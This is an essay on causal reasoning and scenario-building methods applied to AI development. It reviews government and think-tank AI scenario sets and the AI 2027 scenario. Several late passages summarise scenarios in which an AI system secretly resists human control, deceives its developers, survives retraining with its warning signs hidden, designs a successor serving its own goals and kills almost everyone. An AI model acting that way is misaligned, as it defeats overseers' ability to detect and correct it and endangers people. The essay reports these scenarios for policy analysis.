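The philosopher Carl Hempel defended the opposite view, that a full explanation would also have served as a prediction. His example in *The Function of General Laws in History* (1942) was a car radiator that cracked overnight because it was full of water, its cap was tight, the temperature fell below freezing, and water expands as it freezes. Anyone who had known all this the evening before could have predicted the crack. Hempel and Paul Oppenheim generalised the point in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). They argued that in both explanations and predictions, laws and starting conditions together imply the event, and that the two differ only in whether the event has already happened.

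Michael Scriven, another philosopher, objected with the example of paresis, a disease of the brain. Only people with untreated syphilis develop it, but most of them never do. A doctor can explain a patient's paresis by the syphilis, although no doctor would have predicted paresis from the syphilis. Hempel replied that syphilis is then only part of the explanation. That is fair, but the partial explanation is still true and useful, since curing the syphilis in time prevents the paresis. Prediction can also succeed without explanation, as when people predict a storm from a falling barometer, which does not cause the storm.

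Patomäki's *Praxis, Politics and the Future* gives an example from late 1923, when illness kept Trotsky away from a decisive Politburo meeting during a flu epidemic in Moscow, and Stalin seized the opportunity. A historian can trace both the epidemic and the power struggle back from that meeting, but someone following either one as it unfolded would have had no reason to expect them to coincide.

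Bhaskar at first claimed a "radical asymmetry" between explanation and prediction. Patomäki objects that this would mean nothing ever has predictive value, and Bhaskar later softened the claim. In *Dialectic* (1993), he described the future as a possibility that present and past conditions increasingly shape, and that can be more or less likely. The remaining asymmetry comes from what people can find out. An investigator can look for the mechanisms that were active in a past event, but a forecaster would have to allow for every mechanism that might interfere with a future one, including some that do not exist yet.

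### Working back from an outcome to its causes

Suppose an AI developer promises six months of safety tests for a new system but releases it after six weeks. Retroduction is reasoning from an outcome like this to the kind of mechanism that could produce it. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described similar reasoning, which he called abduction. Someone notices a surprising fact, sees that a hypothesis would make it unsurprising, and so has reason to suspect the hypothesis is true. In this example, the company may have feared losing customers to a rival, needed to meet a funding deadline, or believed that six weeks of tests were enough. Managers may also have hidden bad results from the board.

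Retrodiction then asks which known mechanisms produced this particular release. Patomäki uses a procedure of Bhaskar's that has four steps:

1. *Resolution.* The investigator divides the event into parts. The chief executive set a launch date, managers shortened the test plan to fit it, and the safety team did not object.
2. *Redescription.* The investigator restates each part in terms of a theory about its causes. If the launch date fell one week before a rival's, for instance, it may have been an attempt to protect a market position.
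3. *Retrodiction.* The investigator reasons back from each part to earlier causes, using only mechanisms for which there is independent evidence. Studies of other industries might show that close rivals shorten their testing.
4. *Elimination.* The investigator checks the alternatives. If a funding deadline explains the date, the company should have kept to it when the rival postponed its own launch. If the staff sincerely thought the tests were sufficient, their messages from before the launch should say so.

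More than one explanation may remain after the last step. The company may have had both a rival and a funding deadline, either of which would have been enough to bring the launch forward. The early release was then robust to the removal of either cause, because the other would still have led to it.

Patomäki worked back from the First World War in a similar way. To explain the general mechanism, he drew on the economist John Hobson, who argued that inequality left too little demand at home, so states sought markets abroad at one another's expense. To explain the particular war, he added conditions such as the gold standard, Germany's Schlieffen Plan, and the group of about six to ten people who made the decision in each country. He then used counterfactuals to find the branch points, arguing that if one element had been absent, at least some, and usually all, of its effects would have been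 absent too. This assumption is too strong for robust outcomes, such as a war that another crisis would soon have started anyway.

### Competitive pressure among AI developers

Competitive pressure could have caused the early release, and a realist would first ask what structure produces that pressure. Several developers depend on the same investors, customers, engineers and chip suppliers, all of whom can move to a rival, and no authority can make every developer wait. Delay costs a company money even if its chief executive would like to test for longer, so replacing that person may change little.

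This structure creates pressure to hurry, but how much pressure depends on other conditions. The pressure is strong if the rivals are close together, if customers notice new abilities sooner than faults, or if the company must soon raise more money. It is weak if the leader is two years ahead. Companies respond to what they believe about their rivals, and they may be wrong. Around 1960, many American politicians called for more missiles to close a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist.

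Several mechanisms tend to have the opposite effect. Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes, regulators can forbid a release, and engineers can threaten to resign. Companies may also fear that a rival's accident will damage them. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, American nuclear companies set up a joint institute to evaluate the safety of their plants, partly because another accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against the whole industry.

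Different combinations of pressure and resistance lead to different outcomes:

| Distance between developers | Opposing mechanism | Probable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Close | None of any strength | Developers cut the tests that customers cannot see |
| Close | A regulator checks every developer's tests | Testing continues, and developers compete on price or lobby for weaker rules |
| Close | A regulator checks only some developers | Customers and investors move towards the developers it does not check |
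| Close | Customers learn of failures and leave | Developers test for visible faults and neglect hidden ones |
| Far apart | None of any strength | The leader can afford to test, but may spend the time on something else |
| Far apart | Courts impose heavy damages | The leader tests thoroughly unless it expects to escape blame |

The same behaviour can have different causes. One developer may test for six months because it has no close rival, and another because a regulator requires it. Their records look identical, but a new rival would probably change only the first developer's behaviour, while repealing the rule would change only the second's. Someone who extrapolates from the records alone would miss this difference.

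Shortened testing is a contingent outcome if one realistic rule would prevent it, and a robust one if developers would get around every rule that governments are likely to pass. Allan Dafoe's argument that competition selects technologies amounts to a claim that opposing mechanisms seldom last, so it depends on how long those mechanisms last as well as on how strong competition is.

### How actions change the structure

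In *Realist Social Theory* (1995), the sociologist Margaret Archer describes social change as a cycle with three phases. People first find themselves in a social structure that earlier people left behind. They then interact within it, with different interests and resources. Their interaction either preserves the structure or changes it, and the next group of people inherits the result.

One of Archer's examples is a literacy campaign, like Cuba's, in which people who can read teach people who cannot. If each reader teaches one new person a year, a country where 5% of people can read needs five years to reach everyone, and a country that starts at 25% needs two. The starting share determines how quickly the first country can reach full literacy, even if nobody there chose it and everyone wants to change it. Archer separates the phases in time because it is otherwise hard to distinguish what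 people inherited from what they did about it.

For AI developers, a cycle might begin with several companies of similar strength that all need investment. To attract it, they promise rapid growth and sign long contracts for data centres. In the next cycle they must earn enough to pay for those contracts, so delay harms them more. If an accident instead leads them to set up a joint testing body with power over releases, delay harms each of them less, since the others must wait too. Either way, competitive pressure changes between the first cycle and the second, and a scenario that keeps it constant for twenty years needs a reason why nobody's actions altered it.

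### From mechanisms to possible futures

Patomäki derives multiple possible futures from Bhaskar's ontology. If structures have unexercised powers, the present contains more possibilities than will ever be realized. Which ones are realized depends on how mechanisms combine and on what people decide, and people can always act differently than expected.

In *Praxis, Politics and the Future*, Patomäki asks the scenario writer to explain how the present situation arose, state the conditions under which its mechanisms would keep operating, and then carry the narrative forward to a chosen date. Historical analogies can help, provided they compare causes. Politicians who say a crisis is "another Munich" usually compare only the events. Patomäki instead compares the present with the decades before 1914 because he finds some of the same mechanisms in both, such as uneven growth, concentrated wealth,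 and a financial system that produces booms and busts.

His book *The Political Economy of Global Security* (2008) set out three groups of scenarios for the twenty-first century. In group A, great powers compete and arm themselves, and the risk of a catastrophic war grows. In group B, people reform global institutions without a major catastrophe. In group C, a climate or military catastrophe leads to reform. In 2010 Patomäki ranked them by likelihood as follows:

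| Rank | Scenario | Course of events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B2 | Limited wars and economic crises build support for reform |
| 2 | C1 | Global warming brings about reform |
| 3 | A | Great-power rivalry grows towards a catastrophic war |
| 4 | C2 | A limited attack with weapons of mass destruction brings about reform |
| 5 | C3 | Reform follows a massive military catastrophe |
| 6 | B1 | People learn from global threats and reform institutions without such crises |

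He put the chance of forty years of business as usual at less than 10%. The six scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and the war in A could lead to the reforms in C3.

Patomäki treats possibility, likelihood and desirability as separate questions. A future is possible if existing structures, or changes to them, could produce it. He judges likelihood from comparable historical cases and processes already under way. Desirability is a moral question, which he explores through detailed accounts of better institutions. B1 would bring reform with the least human suffering, but he ranked it last. C2 also ends in reform, though he regards the attack that brings it about as a needless disaster that could just as easily destroy democracy in many countries.

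Anna Leander, a scholar of international relations, objected that scenarios with scientific authority could narrow people's political imagination. Patomäki accepts that scenario writers have to be selective, but replies that critics can propose other actors and mechanisms, and that the scenarios should then change. In *Approaching Foresight through Critical Realism*, Boonmavichit and Boossabong warn that when planners ask a group to agree on a future it wants, the group may overlook the economic and political structures that stand in the way. They argue that critical realism is especially useful where injustice and authoritarian control limit what people can change.

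### Are mechanisms too easy to invent?

In a play by Molière, a medical student explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only restates the effect as a power. "The company released early because of competitive pressure" can be just as empty if the early release is the only evidence of the pressure. Allowing for opposing mechanisms makes this problem worse, because no result could then count against the theory. Competitive pressure explains an early release, and a delay is taken to mean that something blocked the pressure.

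Realists reply that a proposed mechanism must have support from other cases and leave traces besides the event it explains. A company under competitive pressure can be expected to watch its rival's plans, discuss them when it sets dates, and hurry more on products that have close competitors. Someone who claims that a regulation blocked the pressure should be able to show that the regulation was in force and that managers took it into account. Ideally, they would also name the possible blocking mechanisms before looking at the result.

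Contrasts between similar cases also help. The economist Tony Lawson uses the term "demi-regularities" for patterns that hold more often than not in a certain place and period. A developer might test its coding tools, which have close competitors, for half as long as its medical tools, which have none. Competitive pressure could explain the difference, but so could stricter medical rules. To tell which, an investigator should look for a third product with strict rules and close competitors.

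These replies only partly solve the problem. Patomäki concedes that decisive tests between theories are rare in open systems, and that rational inquiry therefore depends heavily on researchers' willingness to accept counter-evidence. A sceptic can fairly answer that a method should also protect against researchers who lack that willingness.

The philosopher James Woodward offers a stricter test in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On his account, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second, at least under some conditions. The change must be an intervention, meaning that it affects the second thing only through the first. Suppose a data centre fire delays a rival's next system by six months, and the developer responds by testing its own system for longer. This suggests that the rival's closeness had been shortening the tests. But if the fire also alarms the developer's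 insurers, they may demand the extra testing, and the fire no longer isolates the effect of rivalry.

Woodward agrees with Bhaskar that a causal claim need not state a universal regularity. His account does not require anyone to identify a hidden power, and investigators can use it to decide what evidence to look for. It helps less when a finding has to be applied to a new setting. If a closer rival leads two private companies to shorten testing, whether it would do the same at a state laboratory depends on why it had that effect. If the companies feared that investors would leave, the laboratory may not face the same pressure, but it may if the companies' leaders wanted the prestige of being first. A realist account suggests which mechanisms to consider, and Woodward's test can then show whether changing one of them makes a difference.

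### Can the method say which future is more likely?

In a 2009 review of Patomäki's book, Lars Skålnes asked what scenarios are if they are not predictions. He also suspected that critical realists rely on closed-system models whenever they say anything definite about the future. Patomäki answered that partial closure is enough for rough judgements, and his ranking shows that a realist can order futures by likelihood. But knowing the mechanisms is not enough to rank the futures. Two people who agree on everything in the table about AI developers could still disagree about whether governments will pass an effective law.

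Patomäki proposes to revise such judgements with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that competitive pressure dominates AI developers' decisions. A leading developer then postpones a release after worrying tests. The analyst thinks this had a 20% chance of happening if pressure dominates and a 50% chance if it does not. The revised probability that pressure dominates is

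(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.12 / 0.32 ≈ 38%.

If the postponement had been equally likely in both cases, the probability would have stayed at 60%. Patomäki seems to overlook this when he applies the theorem to Barack Obama's election as US president. He argues that if Obama's policies fit scenario A and its alternatives about equally well, his election made A more likely, because the world was already moving that way. Under Bayes' theorem, the election would then not have changed A's probability, and any increase would have to come from other evidence.

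Events have not clearly confirmed Patomäki's ranking. In the 2023 interview he said that history had mostly followed scenario A, which he had ranked third. B2, which he had ranked first, also begins with wars and economic crises, so the early years of the two scenarios could look alike. A fairer test would have required naming in advance an event that should occur in one scenario but not the other, such as the creation of a new global financial institution by a certain year. Patomäki also acknowledged that in the book he had played down Russia, treated the European Union as more united than it proved to be, and paid too little attention to the financial crisis that was about to begin.

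He defends the scenarios partly by arguing that they are meant to shape history. A warning can prevent what it describes, as when ecological warnings lead governments to create environment ministries and sign treaties. But if the feared event does not happen, telling a successful warning from a mistaken one requires judging what would have happened without the warning. An analysis of mechanisms can still guide action without a ranking. For example, someone who wants AI developers to test for longer can work out that a rule covering only some developers may send customers to the others, without estimating how likely any government is to pass such a rule.

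## Building a set of scenarios from uncertain factors

Patomäki built his six scenarios by asking which mechanisms would prevail. Many scenario planners instead list uncertain factors, combine them in every possible way, and keep a handful of the results. The list makes it harder to overlook a future by accident. But planners still have to choose which factors to list and which combinations to discard, and they can exclude the most important future in the process.

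### From Kahn to Shell

In the 1950s Herman Kahn worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He wanted to know how a nuclear war might start and what would happen next, but no two nuclear powers had ever fought one. So he wrote out possible wars step by step and called these accounts scenarios, a word from film-making. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener applied the approach to whole societies. They first described a "surprise-free" world in which current trends continued, and then variations on it.

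Wack's team at Shell made more progress by sorting its factors into two kinds. Predetermined elements are developments that past events have made almost unavoidable, like the flood on its way to Benares. Critical uncertainties are factors that strongly affect the outcome but whose course is unknown. In the early 1970s the team concluded that a sharp rise in the oil price was nearly predetermined. Demand was growing quickly, American production had stopped rising, and some exporting countries already earned more than they could spend, so they had little reason to pump faster. When and how the price would rise was uncertain.

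Shell's managers still expected cheap oil, so the team worked out what that would require. Companies would have to find new oil at an unheard-of rate, exporting countries would have to run down their reserves to suit their customers, and the market, which had almost no spare capacity, would have to avoid any disruption. The team called these the three miracles. The price of oil roughly quadrupled between October 1973 and January 1974.

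### Two axes

The best-known way to build a set of scenarios uses two critical uncertainties. The planner draws them as crossing axes, labels the ends of each axis with opposite extremes, and writes a story for each of the four quadrants. For example, the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) uses the advancement of AI and the development of workers' skills as its axes. In its "Supercharged Progress" scenario, AI improves exponentially and people are widely ready to use it.

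Managers can remember four futures and discuss them in an afternoon, but a two-factor grid leaves out a lot. Suppose a planner thinks five factors matter and gives each two possible outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. Each corner of a grid that shows only two of the factors covers eight combinations, and the planner will usually describe one of them without mentioning the other seven. Five factors also make ten pairs, so ten planners with the same list could draw ten different grids. In "Supercharged Progress", neither axis determines who controls the AI systems or whether they are secure. The writer has to decide both, and readers may mistake those decisions for consequences of the axes.

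The corners can also mislead if the two factors influence each other. A grid of AI capability against adoption has one corner for very capable systems that hardly anyone uses and another for weak systems that everyone relies on. Both are possible, but people tend to use systems more when they work better, so these two corners deserve less weight than the other two.

### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis keeps all the factors. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed it in the 1940s, partly to work through every possible kind of jet engine. Planners now use it for policy problems that are hard to quantify. They list the factors and the possible states of each, rule out combinations that contain incompatible states, and choose scenarios from the remaining combinations.

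This example uses four uncertain factors in the world around the invented AI developer. AI progress over the next five years may be slow, steady or fast. The field may have one clear leader or several close rivals. Safety rules may be absent, national or international. Developers' tests may be thorough or short. These options give 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 combinations.

Suppose the planner defines international rules as ones that compel every developer to test thoroughly. International rules then contradict short tests, which removes six combinations and leaves 30. The planner may also think that no leader could stay clearly ahead through five years of slow progress, because rivals would catch up. Six combinations pair a clear leader with slow progress, and one of them is already gone, so 25 remain. Finally, the planner may judge that governments could not agree on international rules in time if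 progress were fast. Four combinations pair international rules with fast progress, and two of them are already gone, so 23 remain.

Only the first pair is a contradiction. The second rests on a claim about how technology spreads, which evidence could overturn, and the third is a guess about diplomacy. If that guess is wrong, the planner has wrongly excluded every future in which governments respond to fast progress in time. Planners should record why they ruled out each pair, so that others who disagree can restore it. The planner then picks a few widely differing end states from the 23 that remain and turns them into scenarios by working out how each could come about.

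Going through factors in pairs is practical because the number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of full combinations. In a 2024 survey of methods, written for the AI risk research group Convergence Analysis, Corin Katzke uses Matthijs Maas's term "strategic parameters" for features of the world that largely determine which approaches to governing AI would work. Katzke thinks that people can usually reason directly about four to six of these at most. In one of his examples, Hua and Belfield asked how well the European Union could enforce its competition law as AI developed. Their parameters made 486 combinations, so they mostly assessed the law against one parameter at a time. Katzke objects that this misses effects that appear only in combination. For example, someone might normally want human-level AI to arrive in twenty years rather than five, but prefer the earlier date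 if making such systems safe turned out to be easy.

Kyle Kilian and colleagues had attempted something much larger in 2022. They listed 14 parameters with 47 values in all, including the pace of technological change, the region in the lead and the form of international governance. The values form 15,116,544 combinations but only about a thousand pairs. They surveyed experts about each parameter, used software to find clusters in the answers, and described four as scenarios: "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence". Katzke objects that the links between the parameters came from the experts' forecasts. The scenarios therefore show which developments experts expect to go together, and will contain any mistake the experts share.

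### Finding combinations that hold together

A combination of factor states can contain no contradictions and still be unstable. Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, tests for this. Experts score how strongly each state of one factor favours or hinders each state of the others. Analysts then look for combinations in which the other factors support each factor's state at least as strongly as they would support any alternative state.

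A small version needs only three factors with two states each. The invented scores below run from 1 for weak support to 3 for strong support. (The full method also allows negative scores.)

| State | Effect on rivalry | Effect on tests | Effect on rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intense rivalry | – | Favours short tests: 2 | Favours weak rules: 2 |
| Mild rivalry | – | Favours thorough tests: 2 | Favours strict rules: 2 |
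| Short tests | Favours intense rivalry: 1 | – | Favours strict rules: 1 |
| Thorough tests | Favours mild rivalry: 1 | – | Favours weak rules: 1 |
| Strict rules | Favours mild rivalry: 2 | Favours thorough tests: 3 | – |
| Weak rules | Favours intense rivalry: 2 | Favours short tests: 1 | – |

Short tests favour strict rules here because they lead to accidents, after which voters demand regulation.

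One possible combination is intense rivalry, short tests and weak rules. Intense rivalry gets three points, one from the short tests and two from the weak rules, while mild rivalry gets none. Short tests get three points and thorough tests get none. Weak rules get two points from the intense rivalry, while strict rules get one from the short tests. Each part has more support than its alternative, so the combination is consistent. The opposite combination, with mild rivalry, thorough tests and strict rules, is also consistent. In each of the other six, at least one part has less support than its alternative.

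One of those six is intense rivalry, short tests and strict rules, which could come about if a government passed a law in the middle of a race. Each of the three then has less support than its alternative, so what happens next depends on which changes first. If companies get the law weakened first, the race continues under weak rules. If the law reduces the rivalry first, thorough tests follow and the result is the other stable combination. The unstable combination is therefore a branch point, which a planner who keeps only the stable ones will leave out.

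A single score can also change how many stable worlds there are. If the demand for strict rules after accidents scored three points instead of one, strict rules would outscore weak ones even during the race, and only the calmer world would be stable. Analysts should therefore check whether their result holds under reasonable changes to the scores.

Researchers use software for larger problems. The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) describes the world in 2040 using 11 factors, which have 45 possible states in total. These make 4.05 million combinations, and the researchers found that very few could persist over the long term. Identifying those few is useful for studying lasting world orders, but less useful for studying disasters, since a catastrophe can happen during a state of affairs that lasts only a month.

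### How the UK government chose its scenarios

The UK's Government Office for Science developed its *AI 2030 Scenarios* in 2023, with contributions from more than 70 experts, and published them in 2025. The team listed 27 uncertainties, such as whether people can interpret what AI models do and how far countries will rely on global supply chains. It grouped these into five factors: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. For each factor it described two extreme but plausible outcomes in 2030, which gave 32 combinations.

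The team then compared each outcome with every other and eliminated combinations that seemed especially implausible or incoherent. Thirteen remained, and experts voted to help find five that were sufficiently diverse and interesting. In such a small grid, each judgement matters a lot, because ruling out one pair of outcomes, such as high capability with high safety, removes eight of the 32 combinations. The chapter on method gives the totals but does not list the 19 combinations that the team dropped.

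The team left new UK government policies out of the scenarios because officials would use the scenarios to test such policies. It also deliberately left out largely benign futures, since most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action. None of the five scenarios scores more than 3 out of 5 for global cooperation.

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science replaced the set with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which has six factors because the team separated job losses from adoption. Each factor is scored from 1 to 5. The ends of the scale mark the limits of what the team considered plausible by 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI systems substantially better than today's. The team again left out UK policy and treated the likelihood of each scenario as out of scope.

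| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

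AI progress slows in the first two scenarios and continues rapidly in the next two. In Take-Off, progress accelerates until AI systems outperform experts at nearly all mental work, and the leading system secretly resists human control.

Six factors with five scores each would make 15,625 combinations, and there is no sign that anyone sorted through them. The Government Office for Science describes its method as the same as in 2023, but the only shortlist (of 13) and vote it reports are from that year. According to an annex, four of the five new scenarios are rewritten versions of old ones. The team added the fifth, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, and merged the old "Unpredictable Advanced AI" scenario into Take-Off because it overlapped with another. The five therefore came from revising the old set, with help from workshops and peer reviewers,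 rather than from a new search.

Some of the revisions were large. The safety score fell from 4 to 1 between Knife's Edge and Take-Off, and the capability score fell from 3 to 1 between "Wild West" and Open Frontier. With changes this large, the revised combinations might no longer pass the 2023 tests. The scores are also less exact than they look, since Slow Burn scores 3 for access in the main text but 2 in the annex.

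The team did consider how the factors affect one another. In a second annex, they explain, for example, that safety measures tend to lag behind capability and that poor security could push countries to cooperate. The annex gives the direction of each influence but not its strength, so readers cannot use it to calculate which combinations of factors are consistent.

Leaving out UK policy also proved difficult. In Augmented Growth, the European Union and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK, have set shared safety standards for the most capable systems. They could hardly have done so without a decision by the UK government.

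### A larger search and a narrower one

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote the five scenarios in *Advanced AI* for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. They began with 25 factors and kept nine that they thought were important to decisions and reasonably independent of one another. They dropped some, such as a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan, because they act mainly through other factors, and others, such as job losses, because they are mainly consequences. The remaining nine are yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster, and whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models.

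Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The Centre for Future Generations describes four exclusions, each ruling out a pair or trio of answers. Applied strictly, these would leave 210 combinations, so much of the narrowing must have come afterwards, when the team used its judgement to group similar combinations into about ten types.

The team excluded some combinations because they were implausible, but it also excluded some that it did not consider unlikely. It left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models but large-scale misuse does not follow, because it considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

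Other exclusions rest on doubtful reasoning. The team ruled out an arms race between the United States and China unless AI had automated AI research, arguing that governments would otherwise not make AI such a priority. But governments can race because of what they believe, even when it is false, as the imaginary missile gap showed. The UK's Open Frontier scenario also combines slower AI progress with state cyberwarfare and rival American and Chinese blocs. The team also assumed that, without an international agreement, no developer could be a year ahead of all others while America's best developer was less than a year ahead of China's. Taken literally, both would be true if the developer with the year's lead were Chinese.

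Each of the five final scenarios has two endings. To help readers navigate the set, the Centre for Future Generations arranges the scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or several competitors control development. The content of the scenarios comes from the longer list of factors.

One event can lead to different endings within a scenario. In "The Plateau", developers carry out a very large training run in 2027. It brings little improvement in one ending, and progress stalls, while in the other it brings more, but cyber incidents and slower development then hold AI back. The team also gave each scenario yearly figures. For example, training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) initially grows 2.5-fold a year in "The Plateau" and 3.5-fold in the take-off scenario. The team based these figures largely on the stories, so they help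 readers compare the scenarios but are not evidence for them.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, offers a narrower set. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) vary only the pace of AI progress, which may stall, slow, continue or accelerate. They describe each trajectory by scoring AI on nine kinds of ability, including language, creativity and physical manipulation, and add two variants to each, such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI" where progress continues. They do not specify who controls the systems, whether the systems are safe or how governments respond. A planner can therefore combine the trajectories with other factors, but cannot use them alone to work out how a catastrophe could happen.

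According to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Revised Summary* (2025), the group heard a proposal to assess the relative likelihood of each AI capability scenario, but Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities in the published paper. They conclude that the evidence cannot rule out any of the four trajectories, and report that the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict the pace of progress.

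The UK and OECD scenario sets differ in what they treat as predetermined. In every UK scenario, AI improves substantially by 2030, while in the OECD's first trajectory it stays roughly where it was. The OECD paper uses information up to October 2025, and AI systems have improved since then, so a stall would now have to begin from a higher level. The difference still matters because an official who uses only the UK set never has to consider what happens if progress stops.

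### Order, selection and apparent odds

A combination of factors describes an outcome but not the order of the events that led to it. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents prompt developers to improve their safety work and governments to cooperate. If the same incidents happened only after AI systems had gained control of critical systems, as in Take-Off, people might no longer be able to respond. The timing of the incidents could therefore determine which of the two futures occurs, but no factor on the list represents it.

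The Centre for Future Generations had a similar problem with its arms race scenario, which at first ended in open conflict. Outside experts suggested that the two sides might instead settle into a long stand-off, and the Centre kept both endings. None of the nine factors covers whether war breaks out, so the same combination can lead to either ending.

Defenders of the grid can answer that it is only the first stage. For the 2023 set, the Government Office for Science required each narrative to address what might happen before 2030 to bring about its end state. The Centre for Future Generations drafted its scenarios year by year, and some share an opening until an event separates them. In its arms-race and diplomacy scenarios, for example, the automation of AI research follows the same course until 2027. A state-backed training run then produces a leap in the arms-race scenario, while an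 incident called the Nova Breach interrupts progress in the diplomacy scenario. This is a good reply for scenarios developed this way, but the UK's 2026 narratives explain less about how their end states come about. They date a few events, such as a stock market correction in 2028, but mostly describe the world as it stands in 2030.

A set of scenarios can leave out dangerous futures even when each scenario is sound. In both UK scenarios where AI progress simply continues, security scores 4 or 5, and it scores 1 or 2 only where progress has slowed or taken off. So none of the five scenarios includes AI systems that can do most remote workers' tasks but often behave in ways that nobody intended. That combination is plausible, since the Office warns in its annex that safety measures tend to lag behind capability.

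Users can widen such gaps by leaving scenarios out. The Government Office for Science reports that the Department of Health and Social Care assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only the last three scenarios. This left out Open Frontier, in which less capable systems are widely available and hostile actors often use AI to disrupt critical infrastructure, a risk hospitals would have good reason to plan for.

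The teams that built these sets reply that no set can cover everything. The UK team expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios or move from one to another, and the Centre for Future Generations wanted to avoid overwhelming its readers. Both points are fair, but readers can account for a missing future only if they know it is missing. A short list of the rejected combinations, with a reason for each, would let them check whether a team rejected a future or never thought of it.

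Claims of robustness have the same problem. An outcome that appears in all five scenarios of a set is not necessarily robust, because five hand-picked combinations are not a fair sample of the possibilities. The Office concluded from its first set that stronger international collaboration would help in moving towards a better future. That may well be true, but the set contained no highly cooperative world to compare with the others. A better test would use the full list of surviving combinations. If a catastrophe would follow in 20 of the 23 in the small example, it is fairly robust to those four factors, whichever combinations the planner turns into stories.

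Presenting scenarios side by side can also suggest that they are equally likely. A reader who counted them would put the chance of an AI take-off at one in five from the UK set and one in four from the OECD's, although neither team gave any probabilities. Counting is an even worse guide to likelihood when one scenario represents many combinations and another only a few, as can happen when authors group combinations by similarity.

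The Centre for Future Generations decided against assigning likelihoods to its scenarios because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility and the decisions that could lead to it. People disagree about whether rough probabilities would serve readers better, but authors can correct a false impression of equal odds without them. Wack's team showed that cheap oil was the less likely future by listing the three miracles it would require.

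## Writing one path in detail and marking its branches

Some authors start from the present and repeatedly ask what would happen next. This gives them one long pathway with the events already in order, whereas planners who start from a list of factors have to add the order afterwards. The authors can then mark the branch points along the pathway.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario of this kind. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a small research group. The story begins in mid-2025 and follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. It gives many specific figures, such as the 4 × 10²⁷ calculations needed to train OpenBrain's first important system, 200 times as many as for GPT-4.

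### How the authors worked

The authors wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then each later period until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending, and the one they reached was a catastrophe. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people.

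They added a second ending, which took several attempts, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. So they reached the first ending by asking what would happen next and the second by asking how things could turn out better, which gives no reason to think the two endings are equally likely.

### The vote in October 2027

By the autumn of 2027 in the story, a system called Agent-4 is making OpenBrain's research 50 times faster, and a Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain's staff find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned. Someone leaks the findings to the press, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the system. Their decision is much like the board's in the invented case, except that the government takes part in it.

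The endings part at the committee's vote, but they also differ in what happens next:

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| The committee's view of the evidence | Too uncertain to justify losing the lead | Worrying enough to restrict Agent-4 |
| Further work on Agent-4 | Retraining removes the warning signs but not their cause | Researchers establish that it has been deceiving them |
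| Later systems | Agent-4 designs a successor that serves its own goals | OpenBrain builds safer systems whose reasoning people can read |
| The lead over China | OpenBrain keeps it by carrying on | The US government gives OpenBrain its American rivals' computing power |
| Result | AI systems kill almost everyone | People survive, but a small group controls the most powerful AI |

The hopeful ending therefore requires a vote to slow down, and then researchers have to find the fault and build a trustworthy replacement within months. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Kokotajlo himself said that a few months would probably not be enough to solve alignment, and that even a decade might be too short if only people did the research. If he is right, a vote to slow down would often lead to a second, harder vote a few months later, when DeepCent would be level or ahead.

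OpenBrain may not be willing to wait even that long. Qubit's Hungarian article *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* reports that Kokotajlo polled about 100 people by show of hands, roughly 40% of whom worked at leading AI companies. He asked how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answer was that the company would be three months ahead and would give up one month. A show of hands is weak evidence of what companies would do, but a one-month pause would be too short for most of what happens in the slowdown ending.

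Whether the outcome is contingent on the vote also depends on how broadly one describes it. Humans go extinct in only one of the two endings. But the AI Futures Project later summarised the endings as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and most people lose any say over the future whichever way the vote goes. Two endings are too few to show that this broader outcome is robust in general.

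### A best guess that will probably be wrong

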